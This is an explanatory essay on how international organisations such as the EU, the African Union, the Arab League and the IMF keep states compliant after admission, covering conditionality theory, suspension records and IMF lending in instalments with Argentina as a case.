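# Keeping States Compliant After They Join: Suspension, Expulsion and Revocable Benefits in International Clubs

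## Why leverage falls once a state is admitted

In international politics, a club is a group of states that gives its members benefits it can deny to outsiders. Some clubs rest on treaties, such as the European Union (EU), with its single market and common budget. Others have no founding treaty, such as the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Conditionality means making a benefit depend on stated conduct. The EU, for instance, requires a candidate country to adopt the whole body of EU law, the *acquis*, before it may join. Suspension is the temporary removal of some or all membership rights, which the Organization of American States imposed on Honduras after the coup of 2009. Expulsion ends a state's membership against its will, as when the members of the Universal Postal Union voted South Africa out over apartheid. Withdrawal is a member's own decision to leave, as when the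 United Kingdom left the EU in 2020.

In *Membership sanctions*, Buscemi (2025) describes measures between suspension and expulsion, such as asking the member to withdraw or halting some or all services, including technical and financial assistance. She adds that organisations use all of these sanctions cautiously, usually only in serious cases, because punishing one member can polarise the rest. Keeping an applicant out is easier because the club need only do nothing, whereas punishing a member means acting against a state that by then has allies inside. Some clubs and suppliers therefore rely on benefits they can stop later, such as loans paid out in instalments or access to computing power. Whether such benefits work better than membership depends on why clubs lose leverage once a state joins.

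### The external incentives model

The most influential account of how a club changes a state's conduct comes from the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier, who studied the EU's expansion into Central and Eastern Europe. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. *Governance by conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2004) asks when the EU succeeded in getting candidates to adopt its rules. Their external incentives model treats accession as a bargain. The EU sets conditions and offers a reward, which ranges from technical aid to full membership. The candidate's government complies if the reward outweighs what it would lose at home by meeting the conditions. If it doesn't meet them, the EU normally withholds the reward and adds no further punishment.

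Governments find compliance hard mostly for political reasons. A government may lose votes or coalition partners, and it may have to overcome officials, courts or interest groups that can block the change. Sometimes it lacks the staff and money to carry a reform out. Revisiting the model a decade after the 2007 enlargement, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, argued that conditionality works best when the reward is large and near, the club's demands are clear, and its promises and threats are credible. The government must believe that the EU will admit it if it complies and refuse it if it doesn't. Because the candidates needed the EU far more than it needed them, they could easily believe it would refuse them but had more reason to doubt it would admit them. As talks advanced and the EU put more effort into preparing a country, the promise of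 admission became more credible and the threat of refusal less so, so the EU had lost some of its leverage before the accession treaty took effect.

A short inequality captures the core of this reasoning. A state complies if

p × L ≥ C

where p is the chance of a penalty after a breach, L is the loss which that penalty brings, and C is the cost of complying. The product p × L is the club's leverage, the loss a state should expect if it breaks the rules. For an applicant the "penalty" is exclusion, so L is the value of the membership it would miss.

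Suppose a government loses 30 units of value by complying. Before entry, membership is worth 100 units to it, and a breach has a 0.9 probability of keeping it out. Leverage is therefore 0.9 × 100 = 90, three times what the government loses by complying, so it complies. After entry, the probability that the other members agree on a penalty is only 0.1, and the harshest penalty they could realistically impose would take away 60 units. Leverage falls to 0.1 × 60 = 6. In this illustration, the lower probability matters more than the smaller penalty, since it alone would cut leverage to 10, while the smaller penalty alone would cut it to 54.

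| Situation | p | L | p × L | Does the state comply when C = 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| After entry | 0.1 | 60 | 6 | No |
| Only the loss shrinks | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | Yes |
| Only the chance of a penalty shrinks | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | No |

With these values, compliance fails because p collapses; the smaller penalty alone would not have ended it. To restore compliance with L at 60, the club would have to raise the chance of a penalty to one half. If p stayed at 0.1, the member would have to lose 300, three times what membership was originally worth to it. A designer who responds to weak enforcement by writing harsher penalties into the rules may therefore be changing the wrong term. In the published version of *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier likewise identify the credibility of incentives as a crucial condition for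 success.

### What changes on entry

A state has less to lose by misbehaving once it has joined, because the club has already given it the largest reward. An applicant risks everything that membership would bring, while a member already has its seat, vote and market access. The EU treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member, so the EU is left with fines, withheld money and suspended rights. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier judge even the largest of these penalties to be a far smaller loss than exclusion was.

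A state is less likely to be penalised once it has joined, because a single member's veto can then protect it rather than keep it out. Admission to the EU needs the consent of every existing member, so one government with doubts can hold an applicant back. Suspending a member's rights under Article 7 of the EU treaty first requires all the other members to agree that a serious and persistent breach has occurred, so one ally can protect the accused. The voting rule is almost the same in both cases, and if the vote fails, the state keeps the status it already had.

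An admission veto is an imprecise source of leverage, though, because governments don't have to use it for the club's stated purposes. Greece blocked the start of accession talks with Macedonia from 2009 over the country's name, a dispute that had little to do with the formal conditions. By 2017 roughly half of Turkey's negotiating chapters were frozen, mostly because of vetoes from Cyprus and France. In surveys from 2005 to 2010, between 55 and 59 per cent of respondents opposed Turkish membership. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier use democracy and governance scores to show that both countries made early progress but regressed once membership became a more distant prospect.

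The inequality covers this case if p is the extra chance of entry that an applicant gains by complying. Suppose an applicant expects a one-in-five chance of admission if it does everything right, and none otherwise. Its expected loss from a breach is then 0.2 × 100 = 20, so with C at 30 it stops reforming while still outside. High leverage before entry therefore requires applicants to believe both that compliance will get them admitted and that a breach will keep them out.

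Entry weakens some kinds of enforcement more than others. When a member breaks ordinary EU law, most of which concerns the single market, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can open an infringement case and take the government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. None of these steps requires a vote of the member states. The model therefore implies that compliance should slip after entry, but less in market law than in democracy and the rule of law, where governments judge one another.

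### Did the new members slide back?

The EU's new eastern members mostly kept complying with EU law after they joined. Sedelmeier (2008), in *After conditionality*, used infringement data to test the expectation of decline and found that virtually all the new members outperformed virtually all the old ones in the first four years. Sedelmeier (2009), using data starting in January 2005, identified the Czech Republic and Poland as the exceptions. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier compared the average yearly number of "reasoned opinions", the formal notices in which the Commission tells a government that it is in breach, for 2008 to 2015. Most new members still did better than most old ones, with Poland the main laggard. Börzel and Sedelmeier found that newcomers complied better than existing members in three of the EU's four enlargement rounds, the exception being the southern enlargement of the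 1980s.

Infringement counts include only the breaches that the Commission notices and pursues, and several scholars suspected that the new members were passing the required laws and then neglecting them. But Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that studies of how governments apply EU directives in practice have not found the new members to be generally worse. They concede that the overall record appears to contradict their model. The Court's fines do not explain the discrepancy, since old members face the same fines and comply less well.

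Sedelmeier's 2008 article offered two other explanations for the difference, both legacies of the accession process: greater sensitivity to public shaming and investment in the capacity to legislate. *Compliance after conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2016) expanded on capacity. Candidates had built specialised administrative units to put EU law into effect, and these units outlived the incentive that created them. In the terms of the inequality, the years of preparation lowered C, the cost of complying. This is useful to a club's designers because no later vote is needed to keep that cost down.

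Democracy and the quality of government are harder to measure, but results there could do more to support or undermine the model. In the main early test, *Why No Backsliding*, Levitz and Pop-Eleches tracked 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007 on eight Freedom House and World Bank indicators, ranging from civil rights to control of corruption. They compared the yearly change in each score across likely future candidates, countries in accession talks, new members, and countries with no prospect of joining. Their regressions controlled for inherited differences such as religion, urbanisation and experience of statehood, and for how far reform had already gone.

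Reform slowed after entry but did not reverse, a pattern Levitz and Pop-Eleches call "coasting along". The raw averages suggest slight backsliding. On the World Bank's scale, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, control of corruption improved by 0.021 a year during candidacy and worsened by 0.020 a year after entry, while the annual change in political stability went from +0.048 to −0.045. After adding the controls, however, Levitz and Pop-Eleches found that new members were still improving faster than the non-candidates on four of the eight indicators, and doing significantly worse on none.

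This evidence is less reassuring than it first appears. It compares new members with the rest of the post-communist world, so a new member could stagnate and still come out ahead. The strongest result, on Freedom House's democracy score, is partly due to Freedom House raising the scores of almost all the new members in the year they joined, for no reason that Levitz and Pop-Eleches could see except that they had joined. The data also cover at most four years of membership. Levitz and Pop-Eleches raise the further possibility that governments had less reform to undo because the EU may have forced less of it than was commonly supposed. Once they allowed for the EU's tendency to choose promising countries as candidates, the estimated effect of conditionality *before* entry became much weaker, especially for the governance indicators.

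Their explanation for the missing reversal is that other ties took over part of the work of the membership incentive:

- **Money.** Countries that received more EU aid per head improved faster in government effectiveness, and accounting for aid shrank the apparent effect of candidacy by about a fifth to a quarter. Aid had no such link with corruption or the rule of law.
- **Trade.** Heavier trade with the EU went with progress on democracy and corruption, but it explained almost none of the new members' lead.
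- **Travel and migration.** Countries whose citizens travelled abroad more, or lived in Western Europe in larger numbers, made faster progress on corruption and the rule of law. The migration result rests on only three years of data.
- **Peer pressure.** Commission officials told the researchers in interviews that ministers disliked being the laggard in the room.

A survey of 1,200 Bulgarians in July 2008 suggests how migration might matter. Respondents who had worked or travelled in the West, or whose relatives had, did not rate officials as more corrupt than other respondents did, but they were less satisfied with the government's efforts against corruption and more likely to protest, strike or contact a politician. Such voters can impose a penalty that no foreign government can veto. The evidence is correlational, however, and people who go abroad may differ from those who stay in ways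 the survey did not measure.

Later events gave less support to the optimistic reading. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and in Poland from 2015 concentrated power and weakened the checks on it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard both cases as clear breaches of liberal democratic rules that the EU could not redress because it lacked credible sanctions. The Commission had more success where Hungary's measures also broke ordinary EU law, but even that came late. After it challenged the forced early retirement of judges, the government mostly compensated them instead of reinstating them. Romania's government, by contrast, largely backed down under EU pressure in 2012, after defying the constitutional court while trying to impeach an unpopular president. Its hold on office did not depend on winning that dispute. For a government that needs illiberal methods to stay in power, C may be so high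 that even the leverage of the pre-entry years would not be enough.

*The democratic backsliding paradigm in enlarged European Union countries*, a study of 18 countries using V-Dem democracy indicators, finds backsliding in Hungary, Poland, Serbia and Turkey, and much less elsewhere. Serbia and Turkey were outside the EU, so the loss of the membership incentive on entry cannot fully explain the pattern. Reversals on corruption control were more widespread. A contribution to the London School of Economics (LSE) blog (2020) reports them in most of the Central and Eastern European members since the mid-2000s. Protection of minorities held up better, partly because opposition parties that favoured minority rights kept pressing for it after entry. The size of the decline in corruption control depends on the measure. In World Bank data that Sedelmeier and Lacatus (2019) compiled in *Does monitoring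 without enforcement make a difference*, the eight countries that joined in 2004 averaged 99 per cent of their entry-year level over the next six years.

### Monitoring after entry: Bulgaria and Romania

Before Bulgaria and Romania joined, the EU knew that its leverage would drop once they did and that neither country had finished its reforms. In December 2006, weeks before entry, the European Commission set up the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, which it describes as a transitional measure to help the two countries remedy their shortcomings. It covered the courts and corruption in both countries, and organised crime in Bulgaria. Bulgaria had six benchmarks to meet and Romania four. The Commission published reports twice a year at first, and roughly once a year from 2013.

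The penalties behind the reports were slight. Two safeguard clauses in the accession treaty let the Commission take "appropriate measures" during the first three years. The only measure it spelled out was that other members could stop recognising Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions, and Sedelmeier and Lacatus found no report that led to a concrete threat to do so.

Scholars disagree about whether money backed the monitoring. Bulgaria lost €520 million of EU funds in 2008. The Commission froze €300 million in July over suspected fraud, and Bulgaria lost another €220 million in November when the Commission declined to renew the accreditation of the agencies that paid the money out. Levitz and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Monitoring, Money and Migrants*, treat the safeguard clauses and EU funding as continued conditionality and partly credit them for the absence of serious backsliding. Sedelmeier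 and Lacatus reply that the freezes punished specific misuse of funds, which the Commission can do to any member, and that it had no power to withhold money for failing a benchmark. Their legal argument is stronger. However, they concede that the freezes may have looked like punishment for poor reports, and leverage depends on what the government expects.

The results were mixed. Levitz and Pop-Eleches found that Bulgaria's and Romania's scores for corruption control and judicial independence fell more after entry than those of the 2004 entrants, but neither fall was statistically significant. With two countries and about two years of data, only a very large fall would have been significant. Sedelmeier and Lacatus examined compliance with the monitoring itself. They scored the Commission's verdict on every anti-corruption recommendation in the reports from 2007 to 2015, from 0 (no progress)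 to 3 (very good progress or completion), which gave 600 observations. Romania scored consistently better than Bulgaria and reached a high level by 2015. Bulgaria improved only modestly, and its scores in 2014 and 2015 were below earlier peaks.

The scores were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3, with the World Bank's measure of corruption control. On that measure, both countries averaged 97 per cent of their 2007 level in the years after entry, slightly worse than the unmonitored entrants of 2004. They might have done worse without the reports, but nobody has a good way of telling. The clearest effect that Sedelmeier and Lacatus identify, mainly from interviews in Romania, is that the reports helped defend existing reforms. Romania had set up an anti-corruption prosecution office and an agency that checked officials' assets. In 2010, after the constitutional court had struck down many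 of the agency's activities, parliament moved to curtail its powers. A highly critical Commission report followed in July, and parliament voted to restore the agency, although with a weaker mandate. The reports helped domestic campaigners mobilise and made it embarrassing for politicians to undermine reforms openly.

From 2010 some member states added a stronger incentive. Bulgaria and Romania wanted to join the Schengen area, in which states drop passport checks at their shared borders, and entry required unanimity. Several governments made their consent depend on progress under the monitoring, and BNT News (2023) reports that the Netherlands cited it as one reason for vetoing Bulgaria. Bulgaria's record hardly improved, even though the enforcers again held a veto, as they had before admission, which should have raised compliance sharply. Sedelmeier and Lacatus's Romanian interviewees thought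 the link had done little good and perhaps some harm, since the Commission had already judged that both countries met Schengen's own conditions and the government could call the new demand illegitimate. The monitoring had a similar weakness from the start, because it applied to only two members; Croatia joined in 2013 without it. The Loop's *Enlargement and the rise of endless conditionality* says existing members would probably welcome financial sanctions on future members, but warns that aiming them only at "suspicious" newcomers, often from the East, could deepen divisions.

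The transitional measure lasted more than sixteen years. The Commission concluded in 2019 that Bulgaria had met its obligations, and in 2022 that Romania had, but it waited for both countries to fulfil outstanding commitments before ending the measure in September 2023. The European Commission's *Closing of the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania* (2023) records the last reforms to be settled. Bulgaria's parliament passed an act in May 2023 making the prosecutor general accountable under the criminal law, and Romania revised its criminal codes in June. By then, both reforms were also commitments in the countries' plans for spending EU recovery money, which the Commission pays out in instalments as governments reach agreed milestones. A payment therefore depended on each reform by the time it was made, although the timing does not prove that the money prompted either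 one.

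## What suspensions have achieved since 1939

Bulgaria and Romania kept their membership rights while they were monitored, but other organisations have suspended members. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas analyse 488 cases from 1914 to 2022 in which a state left an international organisation or the other members pushed it out. They class 387 as withdrawals and 101, the earliest from 1939, as suspensions. The cases show that suspension is rare, that powerful states tend to escape it, and that most suspended states eventually return. It is much harder to establish whether suspension makes governments change their conduct.

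### What counts as a suspension

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas took their list of 534 organisations from the Correlates of War project, which provides academic data on international politics. Each organisation has at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat, as they explain in an article for the political science site Good Authority. These criteria exclude informal groups such as the G7, so Russia's exclusion from the G8 in 2014 is not among the 101 suspensions. They also exclude treaties with no permanent headquarters, such as the arms control treaty New START, and executive agreements such as the Paris climate accord. The figures are therefore a weaker guide for a club with no treaty or staff of its own.

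*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) records the date each exit took effect. It relies mainly on news reports, because organisations announce membership changes in different ways and in no common place, and adds evidence from archives and other sources. This method probably misses some exits from small bodies that reporters had little reason to cover.

The researchers count a case as a suspension if the required share of members temporarily removed a state's membership for breaking a rule. They also count expulsions, because organisations use the two words interchangeably and only a handful of expulsions have proved permanent. Milder penalties, such as halting technical assistance, do not seem to count because they leave membership in place. Clubs probably punish their members more often than the total of 101 cases implies.

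Many charters state when members may suspend one another, but organisations have also suspended members without such a clause. *Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) examines whether such improvised measures were legal when organisations used them against Russia after it invaded Ukraine. A club can at least avoid that dispute by writing the power to suspend into its charter.

### Which states escape

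Hundreds of organisations made 101 suspensions in 84 years, little more than one a year in total. Almost 70 per cent followed political backsliding, meaning coups, serious election irregularities or large losses of democracy and human rights. Only about thirty followed any other kind of breach, which is very little evidence for predicting how a club would enforce rules on trade, weapons or technology. Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, as organisations paid more attention to democracy and human rights. They peaked in 2013 and then declined until 2022, when the published dataset ends.

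Regional organisations differ widely in how often they suspend members. Hardt and Sasley (2018), in *Incidences of Membership Suspension*, counted 13 suspensions across five organisations between 1991 and 2014. The African Union (AU) and its predecessor imposed ten, the Arab League two and the Organization of American States one. The EU and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) imposed none. Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, also points to great variation in whether regional organisations respond to violations of democratic norms at all, even in democratic regions.

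Power accounts for part of this variation. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's statistical analysis, organisations were significantly less likely to suspend a state that was allied with a regional power, had more natural resources such as oil, or had a larger economy. Punishing such a state would probably also hurt the other members, who may buy its oil, trade with it or fear a quarrel with its ally. The chance of a penalty, p in the inequality above, therefore depends on the member as well as on the rules, so the same clause may deter a poor state with no allies but not a large oil exporter.

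Suspension for backsliding was also more likely in organisations with a larger share of democratic members. An earlier article by the same researchers, *Credible Commitments?* (2019), attributes the uneven record to a combination of geopolitics and institutional rules. The EU suspended nobody in the years that Hardt and Sasley studied, even though most of its members were democratic. This is consistent with its requirement for near-unanimity, but there were also no coups in its member states to punish.

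Several cases do not fit these tendencies. The Arab League, which autocratic governments dominate, suspended Libya and Syria in 2011 for violence against protesters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recall in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) that they started their research because this decision surprised them so much. Having oil did not prevent Libya's suspension, or Russia's in 2022.

Russia's case is also useful evidence because many organisations had to respond to the same state's aggression. In *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, Burmester and von Borzyskowski examined more than 90 bodies in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025, whose responses ranged from inaction to expulsion. They estimated when each body first took an exclusionary measure and how its response escalated, and found that members' preferences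 and the organisation's authority jointly shaped the timing and type of measure. A designer can set an organisation's authority in advance but has much less control over what its members will want when a breach occurs.

### What a suspended state loses

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that leaving an organisation, by choice or by force, mainly damages a state's reputation. Investors and other governments take the exit as a sign that the state may abandon other commitments. According to their book, after an exit political risk firms are more likely to downgrade the country, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a non-permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council.

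One of the book's chapters, *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), separates reputational from material losses for states that withdrew. It focuses on economic organisations, which make up more than half of the dataset. Withdrawal was associated with higher perceived political risk and lower investor confidence, but the average material loss was limited. The researchers had expected this, because states choose which organisations to leave, can replace what they lose, and may gain something by leaving.

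These results apply only partly to suspended states. A suspended state does not choose which organisation it loses or when, so its material loss could be larger. But its reputational loss is harder to attribute to the suspension, because a coup or a stolen election alarms investors before any organisation votes. Some of the downgrade that follows a suspension would have happened anyway.

According to the Good Authority article, exits sometimes prompt reforms in states and in organisations, but exit alone rarely brings about deep change. A designer can expect suspension to harm mainly a state's reputation unless the state also loses a valuable material benefit along with its membership rights.

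### Why the effect is hard to measure

To know what a suspension achieved, a researcher has to estimate what the same government would have done without it. Comparing the country before and after the vote cannot separate the effect of the suspension from the effect of the crisis that provoked it. Comparing suspended states with backsliding states that were not suspended is better but still misleading, because the states that avoided suspension tend to have more oil, larger economies and stronger allies, all of which also affect how a government responds to pressure. If poor and isolated governments give in more easily to pressure of any kind, suspension will look more effective than it would be against a rich and well-connected member.

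Suspensions often coincide with other penalties. Western governments imposed economic sanctions on Russia in the same period as many organisations excluded it, so nobody can attribute later changes in its economy or policy to the lost seats alone. A suspension may also encourage other governments to impose sanctions by giving them a formal finding to act on. Whether to count those sanctions in an estimate of the suspension's effect depends on the decision being made. They count if the question is what a suspension would set in motion, but not if it is whether to add a suspension to sanctions that would happen anyway.

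The data on suspensions leave out the threats that succeeded. Suppose 100 governments would like to break a club's rules. Fear of suspension stops 70 of them, and the other 30 go ahead. The club suspends ten of the 30, and two of those ten return to compliance. The record shows a penalty that worked in two cases out of ten, although the prospect of it deterred 70 governments. But the record would look the same if those 70 had never seriously intended a breach and the clause had deterred nobody.

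The EU and ASEAN have never suspended a member, which could mean either that members comply because they find the threat of suspension credible or that the threat is too weak to deter them. The Hungarian government's conduct after 2010 suggests that the EU's threat is weak.

Much bargaining can take place before a state leaves an organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, used the threat to negotiate lower costs for itself, and stayed. A list of completed exits omits that bargain. A threatened suspension could likewise end with the member giving in before the vote.

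Suspended governments are therefore an unusual group, because the threat of suspension has already failed to stop them. Some, like the member in the earlier example, broke the rules because they expected to go unpunished. Once the club suspends that member, its loss of 60 is certain. If complying would restore everything it has lost, the member is better off giving up 30 to recover 60.

Other governments knew that the penalty was likely and accepted it. A general who has seized power and expects prison if he gives it up may count complying as a loss of 200. A suspension that would lose him only 60 will not change his mind, however certain it is. A club can succeed more often with the first group by making its penalties more predictable, but with the second it needs a larger penalty or a way to reduce what rulers lose by complying, such as a guarantee of safe exile.

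### Why a return is not proof of reform

Almost 80 per cent of suspended states have returned to the organisation that suspended them, and most suspension statements include specific criteria for readmission. These returns do not necessarily show that suspension worked, because about half of the states that withdrew by choice also came back. A new government, for example, may simply want the seat that its predecessor gave up.

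Organisations also readmit some states that have not made all the required changes. Members may want the state's contributions or its cooperation on other matters, or may have concluded that keeping it out achieves nothing. Readmission in these cases shows that the members changed their minds, regardless of what the government did.

In other cases, events outside the organisation remove the offending government. The Arab League suspended Libya on 22 February 2011 and ended the suspension on 27 August, according to dates the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto published from Hardt and Sasley's work. The League gave the seat to the National Transitional Council, the rebels' governing body, while Muammar Gaddafi's forces were still fighting. Gaddafi's government never reformed. It was losing a civil war in which NATO aircraft were bombing its forces, and the loss of the seat can have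 played only a small part in its defeat.

A return can also be short-lived. The AU suspended Mauritania after a coup in August 2005, readmitted it in April 2007 and suspended it again in August 2008 after another coup. The second suspension ended within eleven months. Both returns would raise a return rate based on individual suspensions, although the first lasted only sixteen months.

A designer can learn little about the effect of suspensions from their length either. Of the AU's ten suspensions in this period, nine had ended when the list was compiled, after a median of about 13 months. The shortest, Ivory Coast's, lasted about four months, and Madagascar's lasted almost five years. Military rulers sometimes hold elections within a year or two for reasons of their own, so a return after 13 months might have happened without outside pressure. If 80 out of 100 such governments restored elections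 under suspension, but 75 would have done so anyway, suspension would account for only five of the 80.

Suspension can also drive a member out. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, suspended from the West African bloc ECOWAS after coups, responded by withdrawing and forming their own alliance. Such departures seem to pose limited danger to the organisation itself, though fear of them might make a club reluctant to punish anyone. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), another study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, covers 532 organisations over more than a century. Withdrawals in general did not significantly raise the risk that an organisation would cease to operate, though the departure of founding members did. Organisations were more likely to survive when economically powerful states left, often because the organisation reformed or the state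 came back.

A club may survive and still fail to enforce its rules. After the three Sahel governments left, ECOWAS could no longer offer to restore their suspended rights in return for better conduct.

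## Paying benefits in instalments: IMF lending

A club that grants all its benefits with membership has little leverage over a member willing to leave. It can keep more leverage by admitting a state but withholding some of the benefits. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, does this by separating membership from loans. Membership, which the other members rarely restrict or revoke, gives a country a vote and the right to apply for a loan. The IMF pays out the loan in instalments, also called tranches, and checks the borrower's policies before releasing each one. A borrower that misses its targets may have to wait for the next instalment, though it keeps its vote.

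Paying in instalments also means that an IMF borrower goes without its money when the enforcers cannot agree, so it needs allies to get paid. Under Article 7, such a deadlock protects the accused EU member.

### From application to payment

IMF staff first negotiate a programme of policies with the government. They may insist on prior actions, which are steps the government must take before the vote on the loan, such as passing a budget. The IMF's leverage is greatest at this point because it has not yet paid anything. The programme then goes to the Executive Board, whose directors vote on behalf of member countries. Once they approve it, the government normally receives a first payment.

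Later payments depend on conditions of varying strictness. A quantitative performance criterion is a number the borrower must reach, such as a minimum level of foreign reserves. Missing one blocks the payment unless the Board grants a waiver. According to the IMF, the Board may do so if it is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, for instance because the miss was minor or temporary, or the government is correcting it. An indicative target is also a number, and a structural benchmark is a reform, such as a new law or a change in energy prices. A borrower that misses either needs no waiver, but the Board considers the miss when it judges the programme as a whole.

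The IMF used to set stricter conditions for reforms as well, called structural performance criteria, but it has since abolished them (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, 2018). A government that fails to pass a promised law therefore no longer needs a formal waiver from the Board, so a count of waivers will understate how much non-compliance the IMF overlooks.

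The IMF's Guidelines on Conditionality allow staff to set conditions on outcomes or on actions, and each has a drawback. A government only partly controls outcomes such as the level of reserves, which can fall because savers panic. It controls actions such as submitting a bill to parliament, but it can pass the law and then fail to implement it.

Before each payment, IMF staff visit the country, compare its results with the conditions and try to reach a "staff-level agreement", which the Board then votes on. The visit can end without an agreement. In September 2026 the IMF (2026) announced that its staff had held "productive discussions" in Sri Lanka on the seventh review of its loan and that talks would continue. The payment tied to that review had to wait, without anyone needing to accuse Sri Lanka of a breach. Such a delay is much easier to impose than a suspension, and easier to end.

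### Argentina's missed targets

In April 2025 the Board approved a 48-month, $20 billion programme for Argentina under the Extended Fund Facility, which the IMF uses for longer loans. One performance criterion set a minimum for net international reserves, roughly the foreign currency a central bank holds minus what it owes in the short term. Argentina missed this target before each of the first two reviews, and the Board approved the payment both times.

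| Date | Step | Reserves target | Money released |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Board approves the programme | Not yet tested | First payment |
| 31 July 2025 | Board completes the first review | Missed in mid-June | Second payment, bringing the total to about $14.8 billion |
| 15 April 2026 | Staff-level agreement on the second review | Missed by $10 billion in December 2025 | None until the Board votes |
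| May 2026 | Board completes the second review | Waiver for the December miss | Third payment of about $1 billion, bringing the total to about $15.8 billion |

After the first miss, the IMF (2025) said that Argentina had met the other key performance criteria and had acted to correct its reserves. According to the IMF's staff report, *Argentina* (2025), the government requested a waiver, modified criteria and a "rephasing of access", meaning a new timetable for the payments.

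The second miss was harder to excuse because the shortfall of $10 billion was half the size of the whole loan. The Buenos Aires Herald's *IMF pushes for tax reform and faster reserve buildup* reports that the IMF acknowledged a miss by "a significant margin" but said that Argentina's implementation of the programme "remained strong". The government asked for a waiver and for changes to its June 2026 targets to account for the December shortfall, presumably to avoid having to make up the whole amount within six months (IMF, 2026). The Buenos Aires Times' *IMF clears Argentina's latest review, frees US$1 billion in funds* (2026) calls the review quarterly, although the Board completed it almost ten months after the first.

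There is a reasonable case for the waiver. The Herald attributes the miss largely to "dollarization", people moving their savings into dollars, which a government cannot forbid without doing further damage. Argentina's Congress had also passed a budget and reforms to labour, mining and trade rules. Stopping the programme over one number might have punished a government that was otherwise doing what the IMF wanted. But if a borrower can miss its target by $10 billion and still get paid, it has less reason to make sacrifices to meet the next one.

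Another possible explanation is that the IMF feared losing its own money. According to MercoPress (2026), Argentina owed it more than $57 billion in April 2026, or 34.5 per cent of all the Fund's outstanding loans. The Buenos Aires Times' *IMF approves about US$1-billion disbursement for Argentina in fresh win for Milei* (2026) says the May payment brought the total paid out under the new loan to $15.8 billion. That left only about $4.2 billion to withhold, while a refusal that pushed Argentina into default would have put a far larger sum at risk. Large debts therefore lower p, the chance of a penalty, because the penalty would also hurt the lender.

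The Board may have granted Argentina the waiver because it feared a default, trusted the government's reforms or gave way to political pressure. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing many borrowers.

### Who stays cut off, and for how long

A survey by IMF researchers found that non-compliance interrupted 70 per cent of IMF programmes at some point in the 1990s. In a 2005 review, the IMF reported that permanent interruptions had become less common, but temporary interruptions, average delays and waivers for missed structural criteria had not declined. Governments were carrying out more of the waived conditions, which the IMF considered consistent with a greater focus on critical conditions. But it noted that waivers still gave governments leeway after the fact, especially over when to carry out reforms.

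The political scientist Randall Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, examined what happens after lending stops. He followed 53 African countries month by month from 1990 to 2000 and measured how long each stayed in good standing and how long it stayed cut off, a period he called the punishment interval. He then tested whether a country's ties to the United States, France or Britain, all influential members of the Board, affected the length of that interval, controlling for economic conditions and domestic politics.

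Falling reserves helped predict when a programme would stop, but not when it would resume. Inflation and credit growth predicted neither. Stone attributes the difference between stopping and resuming to the IMF's procedure. When a borrower misses a performance criterion, payments usually stop automatically, without Board discussion. The Board has to vote to restart them and can soften the conditions first, which gives powerful members an opportunity to help borrowers they favour.

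The differences in waiting time were large, though some of the estimates are imprecise:

- **French ties.** Members of the CFA franc zone, a currency area backed by France, waited almost 17 months less on the best estimate, and at least six months less with 95 per cent confidence. Countries that voted like France at the United Nations also returned sooner.
- **British ties.** Membership of the Commonwealth shortened the wait by about a year, but the plausible range ran from two weeks to two years.
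- **American aid.** Going from the most to the least aid lengthened the average wait from under six months to almost 24, on the best estimate. The difference was at least 4.7 months with 95 per cent confidence.

Stone also found that countries with more American aid had their programmes interrupted more often. With 95 per cent confidence, a country without aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was at its height. This is consistent with the inequality, since a government that expects a short interruption has less to lose from a breach and so breaches more often. The estimates for French and British ties were too imprecise to show the same pattern.

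One objection is that American aid might itself worsen economic policy and so cause more breaches. Stone replies that anyone who argues this must explain why aid from France, Britain and other rich countries had no such effect. Unreliable data could also make the economic criteria look less important than they were, but Stone points out that IMF staff judged compliance with the same figures. The study is observational and covers only the 1990s, so it is better evidence that patrons mattered than of how many months of difference their help makes today.

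Stone's results also bear on a dispute over why the IMF is lenient. The economist Roland Vaubel argued that the IMF is inclined to lend because lending justifies its budget, while the rich countries that fund it would prefer stricter enforcement. If so, enforcement should be strictest where those countries pay most attention. Stone found the opposite and concluded that the rich countries were interfering. Vaubel's account suggests that they should supervise the IMF more closely, but Stone's suggests that this would make the problem worse and that the IMF needs more independence. Stone's evidence also suggests that a club's designers should consider who can restart a benefit as carefully as who can stop it.

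Some leniency might still be justified if cutting off a poor country risked violence. Stone tested this and found no evidence that coups were rarer while a country was in good standing, but cabinet governments lasted longer, by more than a year on his best estimate. A government whose payment is withheld can therefore lose office as well as money, which raises L and gives its patrons a stronger reason to intervene.

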